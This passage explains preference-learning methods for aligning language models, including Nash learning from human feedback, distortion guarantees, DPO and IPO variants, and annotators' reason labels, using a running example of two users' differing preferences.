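Unlike the Borda count, the solution also doesn't depend on which answers developers sampled. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' three-answer example, Nash learning would choose the answer with the highest mean value. Most people prefer this answer to each of the others, but it loses on the Borda count.

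*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model and proves that the resulting game has exactly one solution. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simpler method, training the policy against itself, is equivalent to online IPO. It also finds that this method may be unstable and adds a stabilising step. IPO, a variant of DPO, can therefore be used to seek the Nash solution if it trains on fresh answers.

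Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on distortion, which they define as the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value achieved. If users' Bradley-Terry rewards range from 0 to a large number $R$, its worst-case distortion is about $R/2$. RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher, and exponentially higher when the policy must stay close to a reference model. It is unbounded if developers don't draw the answers for comparison independently from the same distribution. Choosing informative pairs, as GAP-DPO does, violates that condition, but this matters only when the labels pool several users' choices.

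A good worst case doesn't ensure a good result for a particular population. In the earlier example of Ana's and Ben's groups, the short answer narrowly wins the pooled comparisons. Without a penalty, a model trained with Nash learning therefore always gives the short answer, as it would with DPO, and the mean value is 1.2.

Even a perfect ratio of 1 would give these users only 1.6, the value of always writing the detailed answer, whereas giving everyone their favourite would give them 2.8. Distortion compares a method only with other policies that treat all users alike, and the Nash game uses the preferences of the whole population, so both aim at a fair compromise. Developers could play a separate game for each user, but if Ana's preferences are consistent, the solution without a penalty is her favourite answer, which a personal reward would also identify. Gölz and colleagues ask whether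 a little more information could reduce distortion. In the same example, one past choice from each user was enough to do far better than any single policy can.

### Whether better labels would be enough

A sceptic could argue that these objectives mostly compensate for poor data. A preference label records which answer won, but the reason might be accuracy, caution, length or politeness. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) suggest that annotators also record why they prefer an answer and whether that depends on the context. These labels would supplement DPO and RLHF rather than replace them.

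The vaccine answers show how this could work with the ordinary DPO loss. If Ana chose an answer because the other contained an error, developers can add the same pair to Ben's data in the same order. If she chose it for its depth and Ben is known to like short answers, they can reverse the order for him. This could prevent the problem with Balepur and colleagues' flipped pairs, where training for unusual tastes may also have taught the model the faults of the rejected answers. Other kinds of label can also help, such as choices among three answers, which can reveal hidden groups of users that single anonymous pairs do not.

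The proposal comes from a position paper without experiments. Recording reasons takes annotators more time, and Wang, Ali and colleagues warn that vague or inconsistent reasons can add noise.

For Ana and Ben, the sceptic has the stronger case. P-DPO mainly changes the model's input, and A-IPO depends on labelled intents, which developers could put in an ordinary DPO prompt. Developers could likewise use TIPO's step scores to find the decisive moment in a task and build pairs that differ only in the next action. None of the four papers shows that its loss beats plain DPO when both have the same extra labels.

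Some goals need a different objective from DPO's, however good the labels are. DPO will exaggerate a majority even when every label is correct, so a model meant to reflect the range of opinion in a country needs something like GDPO's calibration term. A clinic that prints one vaccine leaflet for all its patients has to choose a compromise, even if it understands why Ana and Ben disagree.
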